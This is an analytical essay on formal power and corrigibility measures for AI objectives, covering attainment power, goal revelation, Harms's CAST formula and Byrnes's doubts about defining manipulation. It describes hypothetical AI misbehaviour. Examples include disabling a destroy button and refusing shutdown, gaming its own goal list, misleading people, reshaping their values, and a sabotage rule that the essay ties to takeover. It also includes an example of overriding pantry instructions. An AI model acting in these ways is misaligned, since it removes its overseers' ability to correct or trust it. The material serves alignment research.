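
I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals and ζ (zeta) is a number greater than 1. A person who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of attainment power.

Setting the exponent ζ above 1 makes unreliable goals count for less. Suppose one woman can choose between two certain outcomes, A and B, and another can choose between two coin tosses, one of which gives A or B and the other C or D. Both have an empowerment of 1 bit. With ζ = 1, both also have an attainment power of 1 bit, because the first can attain two goals with probability 1 and the second can attain four with probability 1/2 each. With ζ = 2, the first still has 1 bit, but the second has log₂ (4 × 0.25) = 0.

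Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from requirements that they think any such measure should meet:

| Requirement | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Only the chances of success matter, not which goals they belong to. A better chance at any goal raises power. A goal with the same chance in two states doesn't affect which of them ranks higher. Unreachable goals add nothing. | Power depends on a sum over goals |
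| Moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | Each term in the sum rises faster as C grows |
| Discounting every goal equally doesn't change which states rank higher | Each term is C^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
| In two situations that have nothing to do with each other, a person's power adds up | The outer function is a logarithm |

Heitzig and Potham prove that these requirements, together with a list of goals that covers every state, allow only one formula, up to the choice of unit. In 2025 they had called the logarithm a somewhat arbitrary choice, so the last row is an improvement. But the requirements for C leave two functions open, and Heitzig and Potham say they took the simplest ones. The requirements also don't fix ζ, for which they suggest 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical, with log₂ k bits for a person with full control over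 k outcomes and −log₂ k for a person whose outcome is pure chance.

The second requirement is easy to doubt. Suppose one man ends up in the kitchen whatever he does, while another would reach the kitchen 60% of the time if he tried to, and the garden 40% of the time if he tried that instead. With ζ = 2, the first man scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits and the second scores log₂ (0.36 + 0.16) = −0.94 bits, so the man with no choice scores higher than the man with an unreliable one. Heitzig and Potham would say that the negative figure reflects how much chance decides for the second man. That is coherent, but a robot acting on this measure could take a poor choice away from someone and count that as an improvement.

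The hallway with four doors can illustrate the whole calculation. Suppose γ = 0.9, ζ = 2, and the man stays in whichever room he enters. The goals are the four rooms and the hallway, since Heitzig and Potham want every state to belong to at least one goal. Otherwise the sum could be zero and its logarithm minus infinity. The doors have no labels, so the man picks the right one only 90% of the time.

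1. He is already in the hallway, so that goal has C = 1.
2. Each room has C = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, one factor for the delay and one for the mistakes.
3. The sum is 1² + 4 × 0.81² = 3.62.
4. His attainment power is log₂ 3.62 = 1.86 bits.

If the robot puts labels on the doors, the man stops making mistakes, each room has C = 0.9, and his attainment power rises to log₂ 4.24 = 2.08 bits. His empowerment stays at 2 bits, because capacity is calculated as if he already made the best possible use of the doors. If all four doors are locked, both measures are log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

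The two measures are still related. Heitzig and Potham prove that attainment power is at least as large as empowerment for a single choice when every result counts as a goal, ζ = 1 and the person never errs. The switch that one time in ten does the opposite of what its user asks gives that user 0.531 bits of empowerment and log₂ (0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits of attainment power. The guarantee fails once the person makes mistakes, because mistakes lower attainment power but don't affect empowerment.

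### What a robot with this objective would do

Heitzig and Potham have the robot choose actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more probable, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. They expect their measure to miss some important part of what power is, and strict maximisation would exploit that omission most. The full objective also adds up power over time and across people, which creates other problems.

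The 2025 paper contains one simulation, in which a robot and a simulated person share a small grid. A locked door separates the person from the rest of the space. The person's goal is to reach a particular cell, but the robot isn't told which one, so it treats every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then step out of the way, without being rewarded for any of these steps.

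The result is encouraging, but it doesn't distinguish attainment power from empowerment. Opening the door also raises the number of cells the person can reach, so a robot maximising empowerment would have had the same reason to fetch the key. Helping the person and opening up space are the same thing in this grid, much as they were in the trials where *AvE* walled its simulated person in with blocks.

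The case for the new measure therefore rests mostly on mathematics. The 2026 paper proves four predictions about very small invented situations, starting with how many options the robot will offer. For a person who chooses with e^(βQ), the best number of options is about

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the best menu length is about six options, which gives the person 1.09 bits of attainment power. Fifty options would reduce their attainment power to −0.22 bits but raise their empowerment to 5.64 bits, so an empowerment-maximising robot would keep adding options forever. Heitzig and Potham rightly count avoiding this as an advantage of their measure. But at the best menu length, the person gets what they wanted with a probability of roughly (ζ − 1)/ζ, which for ζ = 2 is a little over one half. A robot that maximised attainment power would therefore lengthen the menu until its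 user chose wrongly nearly half the time. To reduce the error rate to one in ten, the designer would need a ζ of about 10, far above the 2 that Heitzig and Potham recommend.

The robot will also sometimes ask for confirmation before it carries out an order. Suppose the person gives the wrong order, or the wrong answer to a request for confirmation, 10% of the time, and γ = 0.99. Each goal then has a C of 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. Heitzig and Potham used the same figures in 2025 but found that the robot would ask twice, because the earlier formula didn't discount the first round of questions. Both formulas predict that the robot will sometimes ask for confirmation, but the predicted number of requests clearly isn't very reliable.

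The third proof is about promises. A robot will do task A or task B, and the person has two buttons. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to the labels, a person who makes no mistakes can get either task, which scores 1 bit. If the robot ignores the buttons and just does A, the score is 0 bits. If it plans to respond to the buttons but doesn't say how, the person has to guess, so each task has a probability of one half and the score is −1 bit with ζ = 2. The robot therefore labels the buttons. Empowerment is 1 bit whether or not the buttons are labelled, so a robot maximising empowerment would have no reason to prefer labelling them. More generally, Heitzig and Potham prove that if the person is perfectly rational, a robot that fully maximises their objective does at least as well by committing in advance to the policy it would have followed anyway.

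The last proof concerns whether the robot will let people stop it. The robot can leave a pause button and a destroy button working, or disable them. For most values of the parameters, it disables the destroy button, because being destroyed would permanently end its help to the person. It usually leaves the pause button working. In one numerical example, the person has a baseline of 100 bits with the robot's help and 90 without, and the robot keeps the pause button only if it expects the person to press it in less than about one step in eleven. The more useful the robot is, the less pausing it accepts. Heitzig and Potham describe their robot as corrigible, mostly because it asks for confirmation, but a robot that disables its own destroy button is not corrigible in the usual sense.

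Heitzig and Potham also predict several behaviours without proving them. They expect the robot to follow social norms that help most people get what they want, and to hand over something dangerous only if it thinks the person is very unlikely to come to harm with it. They expect some unwelcome behaviour too. A robot doing research might produce findings only it can understand, and so gain more power than it gives. It might also mislead people about one another when accurate beliefs would leave everyone less able to reach their goals. They suggest a penalty for false beliefs, and call for independent attempts to break the scheme and for tests with real people.

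### Between attainment and capacity

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, work out how attainment power and empowerment are connected. The link is a third quantity, *goal revelation*, which is the amount an onlooker could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If G is the goal and ξ is the sequence of states that follows, goal revelation is the mutual information I(G; ξ). For N possible goals, all equally likely as far as the onlooker knows, it can't exceed log₂ N bits. The main theorem puts it between the other two:

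B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ E

E is the version of empowerment in which the person can react to events along the way. B is a lower bound that rises with attainment power.

The upper limit holds because a goal affects the world only through the person's actions. The outcome therefore can't carry more information about the goal than the actions can transmit.

For the lower limit, imagine that the onlooker guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. If people mostly attain their goals, this guess is mostly right. A standard result, *Fano's inequality*, converts the highest possible error rate e into a minimum amount of information:

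B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂ (N − 1), with e = 1 − (Σ C^ζ)/N

where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. (If e is as high as it would be for random guessing, B is zero.) For two goals that the person attains 90% of the time, with ζ = 1, the error rate is at most 0.1 and B = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. With ζ = 2 the same person gets a floor of only 0.30 bits, because squaring makes the success rate look worse than it is. The argument also requires that nobody can attain two goals at once, since the onlooker could not then tell which one the person was after.

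A robot that raises attainment power also raises the lower bound on every quantity above it in the chain, but a robot that raises empowerment or revelation may leave people with nothing they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues support the second claim with two counterexamples.

One is the robot's choice between four goals and a board of seven switches, over three steps. Empowerment favours the switches, and the other two measures favour the goals:

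| What responds to the person | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four goals | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |
| The seven switches | 9 bits | 0 | 0 |

When only the switches respond, a person pursuing any of the four goals tries and fails in exactly the same way, so an onlooker can't tell which goal they have. The person might signal their goal with the switches, but that would reveal at most 2 bits and wouldn't help them attain it. With m switches, N goals and T steps, empowerment is T log₂(m + 1) bits when only the switches respond and log₂(NT + 1) bits when the goals are attainable. In this example, two switches are enough to make empowerment higher without attainable goals, at 4.75 bits compared with 3.70.

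The other counterexample is an interface with crossed wires. A person has two possible goals and a button for each. The right button brings about the right goal 90% of the time, and otherwise the machine fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. An onlooker learns the goal completely when the machine works and learns nothing when it fails, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the wires are swapped and the person presses the same buttons as before, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because each successful result now tells the onlooker that the person wanted the other goal. But the person's chance of getting what they want falls from 0.9 to 0, and the floor B falls from 0.531 bits to 0.

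A robot maximising revelation would have no reason to prefer either wiring. Salge and Polani's measure of obedience has the same weakness, since it gives the highest score to a robot that always swaps left and right. Attainment power does change with the swap, but only if we assume the person keeps pressing the wrong button. Someone who noticed the swap would switch buttons and be back at 0.9. The measure is therefore only as good as the robot's model of how people learn, and in this example the robot models them as not learning at all.

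Both examples are extreme by design, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also checked the quantities in ordinary cases. They generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, in which the person takes one of eight actions and gets one of five results. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as they must. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of the environments, while goal revelation and the attainment floor agreed in 41.8%.

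Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare this to a coin flip, but that understates the agreement, because two unrelated measures would agree on the best of 50 states only 2% of the time. Most of the disagreements were also small. The state with the highest floor was, on average, at the 96th percentile for revelation. However, the test favoured agreement, because every result was a possible goal and no wires were crossed, so neither of the two failures could occur. Agreement also fell as the number of actions and results grew, and real environments have far more than the eight actions and five results tested.

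The same work describes a measure that a company could apply to a product people already use. Session records would need to show how often users attain the goal they were pursuing, and how many of the N goals on the list a session satisfies on average, intended or not. These two figures give another lower limit on revelation, one that allows goals to overlap. With 100 goals, users who succeed 80% of the time and sessions that satisfy two goals on average, the limit is 3.8 bits out of a possible 6.6. If this limit falls over the years, users may be losing control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn against training a system on this number, since the system would then learn to produce the number. The success rate may be a better simple alarm, because revelation can stay high while people consistently get the wrong thing.

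They don't claim that empowerment, goal revelation or attainment power is a safe objective on its own.

### Who writes the list of goals

The seven switches are useless only because no goal on the list mentions them. If somebody wanted to set them in a particular pattern, the board would be the helpful choice. So attainment power solves the problem of useless influence, but what counts as useless depends on the *goal family*, the set of goals the robot sums over. The choice of family can reverse the result, just as the choice of distribution does for POWER.

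Suppose a robot can either stock a woman's kitchen or unlock her front door, and the list of goals has four entries: drink tea, see a doctor, go to work, and visit a friend. Stocking the kitchen makes one goal attainable, which is worth 0 bits. Unlocking the door makes three attainable, which is worth 1.58 bits, so the robot unlocks the door. If somebody replaces "drink tea" with ten entries for ten kinds of tea, stocking the kitchen is worth log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and the robot leaves the door locked. The only change is how finely the list divides one of the goals. The requirement that only the chances matter, and not which goals they belong to, guarantees this outcome, because under it the robot cannot treat seeing a doctor as more important than drinking one kind of tea.

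Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem and suggest that, to avoid anyone having to choose the goals, the robot could treat every possible state as a goal or, where several routes lead to the same state, every possible path. This removes the arbitrary list, but it also makes the switches count again. Over at most three steps, the board offers 1 + 8 + 64 + 512 = 585 paths, while the four real goals offer 28. With no discounting, the person's attainment power is 9.2 bits with the board and 4.8 bits with the goals, so the robot chooses the board again. Without human judgement in the list of goals, attainment power becomes very similar to empowerment.

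Someone has to supply this judgement, and Heitzig and Potham mainly propose extracting it from language models, which contain a lot of information about what people generally want. This needs no data about any particular person, but it also puts the list of goals inside the AI system. A robot that could influence its own list could easily raise its score by adding goals that people can already attain, or by splitting goals that it can easily provide. Heitzig and Potham warn about "convenient" goal sets that lead to wishful thinking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that a robot maximising attainment power can game the choice of its goal family. They leave the analysis of that failure, along with a proposed fix to the system's design, to a companion manuscript.

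Heitzig and Potham mention another option, which is for the robot to weight each goal by how probable it is that the person has it, and to update the weights as it watches them. Ten goals that differ only in the kind of tea would then together count as much as the single goal of having a cup of tea. But the robot would now be estimating what the person wants. The more it relied on those estimates, the more it would behave like the goal-inferring assistants that empowerment was supposed to replace, with the same risk of fixing on the wrong goal. Heitzig and Potham see the speed at which the robot updates its weights as a way to adjust how much it resembles each kind of assistant, but they haven't tested which speed to use.

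## The case for measuring power by the person's own values

A woman with a board of seven switches has plenty of empowerment, and she also has attainment power if someone includes the switch settings in the list of goals. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would say that she has no meaningful power if she doesn't care how the switches are set. In 2024 he proposed a different measure, intended for an AI with one unusual goal. It defines a person's power as how much better the world goes, according to that person's values, because the person acts on those values instead of others.

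### Correction as the only goal

Researchers have usually thought of corrigibility as a restraint on an AI that has some other goal, such as curing a disease. But such an AI has a reason to resist anyone who might switch it off before it finishes. Under Harms's plan, Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), the AI's only goal is that its *principal*, the person or group it serves, can guide and correct it, so it works on curing a disease only if the principal asks.

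Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, explain how an AI whose only goal is corrigibility treats the subgoals that most goals share. The AI keeps itself working because the principal needs a working tool, so it has no reason to resist an order to shut down. It gathers resources only when the principal tells it to. If the principal asks it to maximise a company's profits, the AI asks over what period and by what methods, and makes sure that the principal can halt the work.

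An AI like this has no morals of its own. In one of Potham and Harms's examples, a principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history instead. Potham and Harms count the refusal as a failure, because the AI is pursuing something other than its principal's power. They want people to prevent such abuses through certification of principals, audits and legal liability. They also want technical limits that block some harmful actions whatever the principal orders, which is hard to reconcile with an AI that has only one goal.

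The plan depends on knowing when a principal is really in control, because someone the AI has deceived or brainwashed can still give orders that the AI obeys. Harms therefore tried to define power first and then use that definition to define manipulation.

### Two averages

Suppose Alice is a queen, and the question is how much power she has over her dinner. Harms's formula needs these ingredients:

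- x is the environment, which includes whatever shapes Alice's values and how her servants behave.
- v is a set of values, written as a function that gives every outcome a score. Here the scores run from −100 to 100.
- a is Alice's action, which in this case is her order.
- d is the outcome in the part of the world under study, which in this case is the dish she gets.
- P is the best available estimate of how the world works. It gives the probability of each order and each dish.
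- Q is a fixed probability distribution over all the values a person might have, with simpler values more probable.
- v′ is another set of values, drawn at random from Q.

Alice's *local power*, meaning her power in one environment and with one set of values, is

local power(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

where E stands for an average. In the own-values average, E[v(d)], Alice orders according to v, so a comes from P(a | x, v) and d from P(d | x, v′, a). In the other-values average, E[v(d′)], she orders according to v′, so a′ comes from P(a′ | x, v′) and d′ from P(d′ | x, v′, a′). The formula scores both dinners by v.

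The own-values average uses v′ where a reader would expect v. Harms chose v′ so that Alice's wishes can reach the kitchen only through her order. Her face might also reveal what she wants, but in the formula it always shows v′. Harms had earlier tried comparing Alice's action with doing nothing, but he dropped this approach because servants who read her face would please her whatever she did.

Say that Alice gives pizza 80, cake 10 and broccoli −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If the servants bring the dish she ordered 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time, she gets pizza on 64.5% of nights and each of the other dishes on 17.75%. Her average score is 0.645 × 80 + 0.1775 × 10 − 0.1775 × 50 = 44.5. If somebody with random tastes placed the order, every dish would be equally likely, and the average would be (80 + 10 − 50)/3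 = 13.3. Harms compares three kinds of servant:

| Servants | Own-values average | Other-values average | Alice's local power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the right dish 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring the dish she orders | 70.0 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Ignore her order and read her face | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

In real life, the servants who read Alice's face would bring her pizza every night. She would eat better than with any other servants but have no power, because nothing would depend on what she did. An AI designed around this measure would not offer her that arrangement, though plenty of people might accept it.

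Local power also leaves out choices that make no difference to the person. If Alice gave all three dishes the same score, the two averages would be equal and her local power would be 0. With perfectly obedient servants, her empowerment would still be log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

A reader asked Harms why the AI wouldn't push people into giving orders that are easy to carry out. Suppose pizza is the easiest dish to provide, and the AI forces Alice to say "Pizza, please!" whatever she wants. Her order is now the same under v and v′, so she gets pizza every night in both cases and the averages cancel (80 − 80 = 0). Her power is zero even though pizza is her favourite dish. An AI that maximises this measure therefore has a reason to keep people's actions dependent on what they want.

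### Whose values the formula uses

The AI doesn't maximise Alice's local power directly. Harms averages it over all the values she might have had:

power(x) = E[local power(x, v)], with v drawn from Q

With servants who always obey, and with every whole-number score equally likely for each dish, this comes to about 43.

Harms keeps Q fixed because the alternatives give bad results. If Q contained only Alice's actual values, v′ would always equal v, so the two averages would be identical and she would never have any power. If Q followed the AI's estimate of what she is likely to want, the AI could usually raise her power by making her values more random. A distribution fixed in advance gives the AI no reason to push her values in either direction.

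But averaging loses some of the measure's appeal, because Alice's own tastes no longer appear in it. The seven switches count again to the extent that Q includes people who care about them, and weighting Q by simplicity favors such people, since "all switches off" is a very simple thing to want. Harms calls that weighting a somewhat arbitrary choice. Somebody still has to decide which wants are worth counting, as with the list of goals in attainment power.

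### Values that are easy to serve

An AI that could change Alice's tastes could raise her local power without improving the service. Suppose it made her crave pizza, worth 100, and loathe cake and broccoli, worth −100 each. With obedient servants, the own-values average would be 80 and the other-values average −33.3, so her local power would double from 56.7 to 113.3. If the kitchen cooked pizza well and ruined broccoli, the AI would also raise her local power more by making her love pizza than by making her love broccoli.

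The averaged formula removes this direct reward because the score no longer depends on what Alice actually wants. For the same reason, it gives the AI no motive to leave her values alone. If a treatment made Alice better at saying what she wants but also erased her love of pizza, the formula would count only the first effect. Harms says that an AI maximising power would reshape a person's values entirely if that raised the score.

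His stopgap compares the AI's conduct with a *null policy*, an imagined baseline in which the AI does nothing. Let π be the AI's policy and π₀ the null policy. The gain in power is

gain(π) = E[power(x) under π] − E[power(x) under π₀]

Harms calls this gain "empowerment", though it has nothing to do with channel capacity. His score for corrigibility multiplies it by a measure of how little the principal's values have changed:

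corrigibility(π) = gain(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

V stands for the principal's actual values, and P(V | π) is the AI's estimate of what those values will be if the AI follows π. The function sim is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. One candidate for sim is e^(−D), where D is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Harms multiplied the two factors because he saw no way to say how much change in someone's values a given gain in power is worth.

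Suppose a student would be equally likely to adopt either of two moral outlooks if the AI did nothing, and is 90% likely to adopt one of them after talking with it about the history of philosophy. Then

D = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37

and sim is e^(−0.37) = 0.69. The AI loses 31% of its score, and the loss is the same whether it gave a fair account or a piece of propaganda. Harms admits that the stopgap discourages even a benign conversation about philosophy, and other help with developing better values. He adds that it might lead the AI to brainwash people into unlearning whatever they had learned from it. He said he knew of no better formula.

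### True information

Some critics think the admission doesn't go far enough. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes objects that true facts can also change what a person wants, so an AI that must leave people's wants as they would have been without it could tell people almost nothing. This objection is part of his wider argument that manipulation may have no usable definition.

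Harms replied that he meant *terminal values*, the things a person wants for their own sake, and not the plans they make to get them. An AI can change a person's plans by giving them new information without changing those values. In his example, Harms was driving towards a small town on his way home when he learned that an accident had closed the road, so he took a detour. He still wanted to get home, and reaching the town was only a means to that. By contrast, he doesn't want an AI to change how much he cares about pigs by telling him harrowing stories about them.

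Byrnes accepted that his original wording might have been an overstatement, and added a note to his essay. He still doesn't think the stopgap helps with his own research on AI systems that learn somewhat as brains do. He has ideas for giving such a system a few simple, concrete goals, but doesn't know how to give it one that depends on the difference between someone's terminal values and their plans.

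The reply deals with the shop and road cases, but the pig case is harder. Suppose a woman who has always disliked cruelty learns how a particular farm treats its pigs and stops buying its bacon. She may have applied a value she already had to a new fact, or she may have come to care about pigs for the first time. She might not know which, but the AI would have to, because the stopgap permits one and penalises the other.

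Another reader made the related objection that corrigibility had seemed attractive as a way to avoid the problem of understanding human values, yet an AI can't avoid disturbing values it doesn't understand. Harms conceded that under his formula the AI needs at least a rough understanding of them. He still thinks an AI that learns about values as it goes is better than one whose designers have to specify them correctly in advance.

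### Influence from other people

The null policy also gives the AI bad incentives when someone else is trying to change the principal's values. Suppose a cult is recruiting a man, and it would succeed if his AI did nothing. The baseline values are then those of a convert, so if the AI protects him, his values end up far from the baseline and the AI's score drops. Harms agrees that the AI couldn't even let the man use a general tool, such as a fortress, to keep the recruiters out. In the extreme case, the AI would manipulate him into adopting the cult's values, because he would have held them if it had done nothing.

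The do-nothing baseline becomes even stranger over a long period, because the owner of an AI that really did nothing would probably switch it off and build another one. If the replacement would have changed the owner's values over the years, the first AI has an incentive to make the same changes itself.

Harms suggests fixing this by imagining that the AI does nothing for only a moment. Each minute, a random device would have a one in 10³⁰ chance of freezing the AI for that minute. The baseline is then whatever the principal would value if the AI had just frozen. One idle minute would barely change the principal's values, so the AI could build the fortress on request.

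This is an improvement, but it makes slow changes hard to detect. If an AI raised the probability that its owner holds some view by a hundredth of a percentage point each minute, no single comparison would show much. Over a week, which has 10,080 minutes, the view would go from impossible to certain. Harms suggests adding a penalty for manipulating the principal's past and future selves, but he hasn't worked out what it should be.

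Focusing on the present also helps with obedience. In the simplest version of the problem, the AI acts, the principal gives an order, and the AI responds. An AI maximising Harms's score waits for the order to switch off and then obeys it, even if it is almost certain beforehand that the principal wants it off, because switching off early would leave it unable to carry out any other order. If its score is an average over many moments, though, it may refuse to shut down, because shutting down would leave the principal's future selves without a powerful servant. It might also keep making paperclips because of one early order, however often the principal later called that order a mistake. Giving most of the weight to the present removes much of the motive for both behaviours.

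A reader suggested another way to limit influence, in which an instruction would permit the amount of influence ordinarily involved in carrying it out. "Teach me philosophy" would permit as much influence as teaching philosophy normally involves, and the AI would check with the principal before using much more or much less. Harms thought this promising but saw a loophole. If a propagandist paid AI systems to plant certain views in their owners, an AI could use its permitted influence to do that and use the payment to serve its owner. The reader agreed that both the kind and the amount of influence would have to be typical of the task.

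### How the formula rewards disaster

In 2024, Harms noticed that an AI could score well on his formula by giving each person an outcome that suits them and that people with other values would hate. He wrote that he wasn't sure how much to worry about this. In 2025, he announced that the formula has a much worse defect of the same kind. It measures the difference between two numbers, so an AI can increase its score either by raising the larger number or by lowering the smaller one.

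The severe form depends on the AI having two sources of information about what a person wants. Suppose Alice's order and her face each reveal her score for every dish. The two sets of scores almost never match in the own-values average, where the order reflects v and the face reflects v′, but they always match in the other-values average, where both reflect v′. A servant can therefore tell which average he is in by comparing the face with the order.

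Now add a rotten dish that everyone scores at −100. The servant can adopt this rule:

1. If the face and the order disagree, serve the best dish according to the order.
2. If they agree, serve the rotten dish.

Averaged over Alice's possible tastes, the best of the three original dishes scores about 50, and a dish chosen by somebody else's tastes scores 0. Honest servants therefore give her a power of 50 − 0 = 50. The sabotaging servant gives her 50 − (−100) = 150. But in real life Alice's face and her order nearly always agree, so the sabotaging servant brings her the rotten dish nearly every night.

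A powerful AI could apply the same rule to far more than dinner. Harms meant his formula to describe a correctable AI, but he concluded that it would reward such an AI for becoming incorrigible, taking over the Earth, and turning as much of the universe as possible into something that people with typical values would recoil from.

He considered two repairs. One drops the subtraction and keeps only the own-values average:

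power′(x) = E[v(d)]

The other keeps the subtraction and draws a further set of values, v*, for the face in the other-values average. The order there still comes from v′, but the dish now comes from P(d′ | x, v*, a′), so the face and the order disagree on both sides. In the example, the three formulas give these approximate values:

| Formula | Honest servants | Sabotaging servant |
|---|---|---|
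| Original | 50 | 150 |
| Subtraction dropped | 50 | 50 |
| Extra set of values | 50 | 50 |

Both repairs remove the reward for sabotage, but in this example neither gives the AI much reason to prefer honest service. The two kinds of servant behave differently only when the face and the order match. With 201 possible scores for each of three dishes, two random sets of tastes match about once in eight million draws, so the repaired formulas give almost no weight to Alice's situation, in which they do match.

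Harms also objected that, without the subtraction, an AI that received an unclear order would tend to do whatever most possible values favour. If most values favour having more power, it might gather power until the principal explained what they meant. The version with an extra set of values is more complicated and still contains a minus sign, and he didn't think it captured what people mean by power. He recommended discarding the whole formula except as a cautionary tale.

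### What Harms still defends

Harms warned from the start that the formula was certainly wrong and that building a highly capable AI's training around it would be a grave mistake. Even so, in June 2025 Potham and Harms included reinforcement learning with a formal measure of corrigibility among five proposed training methods. Harms found the formula's severe flaw himself while working on a small problem for a reader. He later reported that none of the researchers who read his work had seemed to notice it and that, as far as he knew, none of his colleagues at the institute had seriously checked the mathematics. This is a good reason to distrust any such formula that few people have tried to break.

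He still defends the goal itself. He prefers to train an AI on carefully chosen examples, because he trusts people to recognise bad conduct in a concrete case more than he trusts an equation. Potham and Harms give several such examples. In one that counts as corrigible, an AI closes an open refrigerator door, because spoiled food can't be recovered while food can easily be warmed later, and then tells the principal in case there was a reason for leaving it open. In another, an AI told to throw away everything in the pantry gives the unexpired tins to a food bank. This counts as a failure, because the AI has replaced its instructions with its own idea of a good result.

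However, a reader pointed out that a collection of examples could mix several ideas of manipulation, and that nobody could be sure which one the AI would learn. Harms proposes starting with narrow, familiar tasks where people agree about what manipulation looks like, training the AI to be passive everywhere else, and gradually relaxing that restriction.

This gradual approach depends on people noticing mistakes and correcting them. Potham and Harms suggest that corrigibility may reinforce itself, since a mostly corrigible AI would help its principal fix the remaining flaws. They compare this to a ball rolling towards the bottom of a basin. Harms has since become less confident in the comparison. A small change to an AI's software can greatly change how corrigible it is, and an AI that behaves almost ideally might still need a completely different design to become fully corrigible.

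Harms also expects the warning signs to disappear before the underlying problem is fixed. An engineer who stops an engine from making a grinding noise can drive the car to check that the fault is gone. Testing a very capable AI this way could cause a catastrophe, so developers might remove every visible symptom and leave the cause in place. He thinks they would need a much better theory of how minds work to know what else to look for. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he called his own plan "extremely dangerous" and said it would be much wiser to slow down research on AI capabilities, if that is possible.

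## The case that empowerment has no usable definition

Harms looked for a formula that would let an AI teach people things without letting it remake their values, and he didn't find a good one. Steven Byrnes suspects that there isn't one to find. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that the everyday idea of empowerment depends on a false picture of how people make choices. (An *ontology* is the set of things that someone takes the world to contain.)

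Byrnes came to this problem through his work on brain-like AI. He would like such an AI to want people to feel good, but an AI with only that desire might strap everyone to a table with a heroin drip. So he would also have it respect people's preferences and social norms. He fears that the first motive would eventually override the second, because an AI that followed norms could still shift them little by little until people approved of the drip. He therefore wants a definition of manipulation that would still work even if a powerful AI had reasons to get around it.

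### From getting what one wants to a will without causes

The argument runs as follows.

1. In the ordinary sense, a person is empowered when they can get what they want.
2. What people want is partly unsettled, and other people or an AI can change it.
3. An AI could therefore "empower" someone by making them want whatever they were going to get anyway. To rule this out, the concept needs a line between manipulation and counsel, meaning honest advice and information.
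4. People draw that line by asking whose free will an action came from, and they imagine free will as something that nothing else causes.
5. Nothing in the world matches that idea, so an AI that understands people well will find no such line.

The claim about free will needs the most support, and Byrnes offers a theory of where the idea of free will comes from. People often treat their own feelings as properties of things, so that a dirty nappy seems disgusting in itself. They do the same with surprise, so an animal or person that keeps surprising them seems unpredictable by nature. Someone watching a woman drink coffee can't predict exactly how her hand will move, but can predict that the coffee will reach her mouth, and calls that reliable result "what she wants". People apply the same idea to themselves and conclude that a self inside them does the wanting and starts things off without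 a cause. Any causal explanation of a want then feels like a loss of freedom, so a man who learns that a hormone from his empty stomach makes him want lunch may feel a little like a puppet.

On this theory, a person is manipulated when someone else's will caused their action. If Bob lies to a man about what a button does and the man presses it, people say that Bob was really the one who acted. For the same reason, they blame a person who tricks someone else into robbing a bank. An AI can avoid being switched off by disabling the off switch or by talking its owner out of using it, and people object to both because the AI's will has replaced the owner's.

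Byrnes adds that people call persuasion counsel if they approve of it and manipulation if they don't. That judgement has to come before the persuasion, since a successfully brainwashed person is glad of it afterwards. He accepts that this picture of free will is partly Western, but doubts that other cultures' ideas would solve his problem.

One reader objected that deception is easy to describe without mentioning free will. Byrnes answered that his theory of free will was mainly meant to show that "manipulation" might not refer to anything precise. Nobody can define a sock mathematically, but everyone can be confident that a definition is possible in principle, and he thinks nobody is entitled to the same confidence about manipulation. His main evidence is that none of the definitions he could find or think of did what he needed. He calls his conclusion a guess, and the failed attempts are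 reasonable evidence for it, though much weaker than a proof.

### Better predictions and weaker limits

Byrnes thinks the problem gets worse as AI improves. An AI that can't predict its owner gives her some information and waits to see what she decides. An AI that can predict her perfectly knows what she will decide after each thing it might say, and if it says nothing. Choosing what to say, or whether to speak at all, then amounts to choosing her decision. Byrnes compares this to writing software or balancing a pile of rocks, where nobody worries about letting the software or the rocks decide for themselves. As AI systems get better at predicting people, he expects them to see people in much the same way.

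If Byrnes is right, an AI could keep a rule against manipulation that no longer affects what it does. He illustrates this with the moon, which seems to follow a person walking at night. An engineer who has this impression can still plan a lunar mission, because the planning relies on physics. Similarly, an AI might keep an intuitive idea of free will but plan with an accurate model of people that doesn't include free will. The AI would still want to avoid manipulating anyone, but this would never change its plans.

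Human experience isn't very reassuring either. Byrnes observes that people who learn how to change what others want mostly use the skill and call it inspiration or leadership. The famous manual on the subject, *How to Win Friends and Influence People*, also avoids the word "manipulate" in its title. An AI with some other strong desire could gradually change people's norms to suit it while classing every step as helpful advice. Byrnes considered making an AI bad at predicting people, as some brilliant engineers are, but he doubts that a very capable AI would stay that way. He is somewhat more hopeful that an early AI would share people's mistaken intuitions and do enough useful work before it outgrew them, since people have built science and governments with those intuitions.

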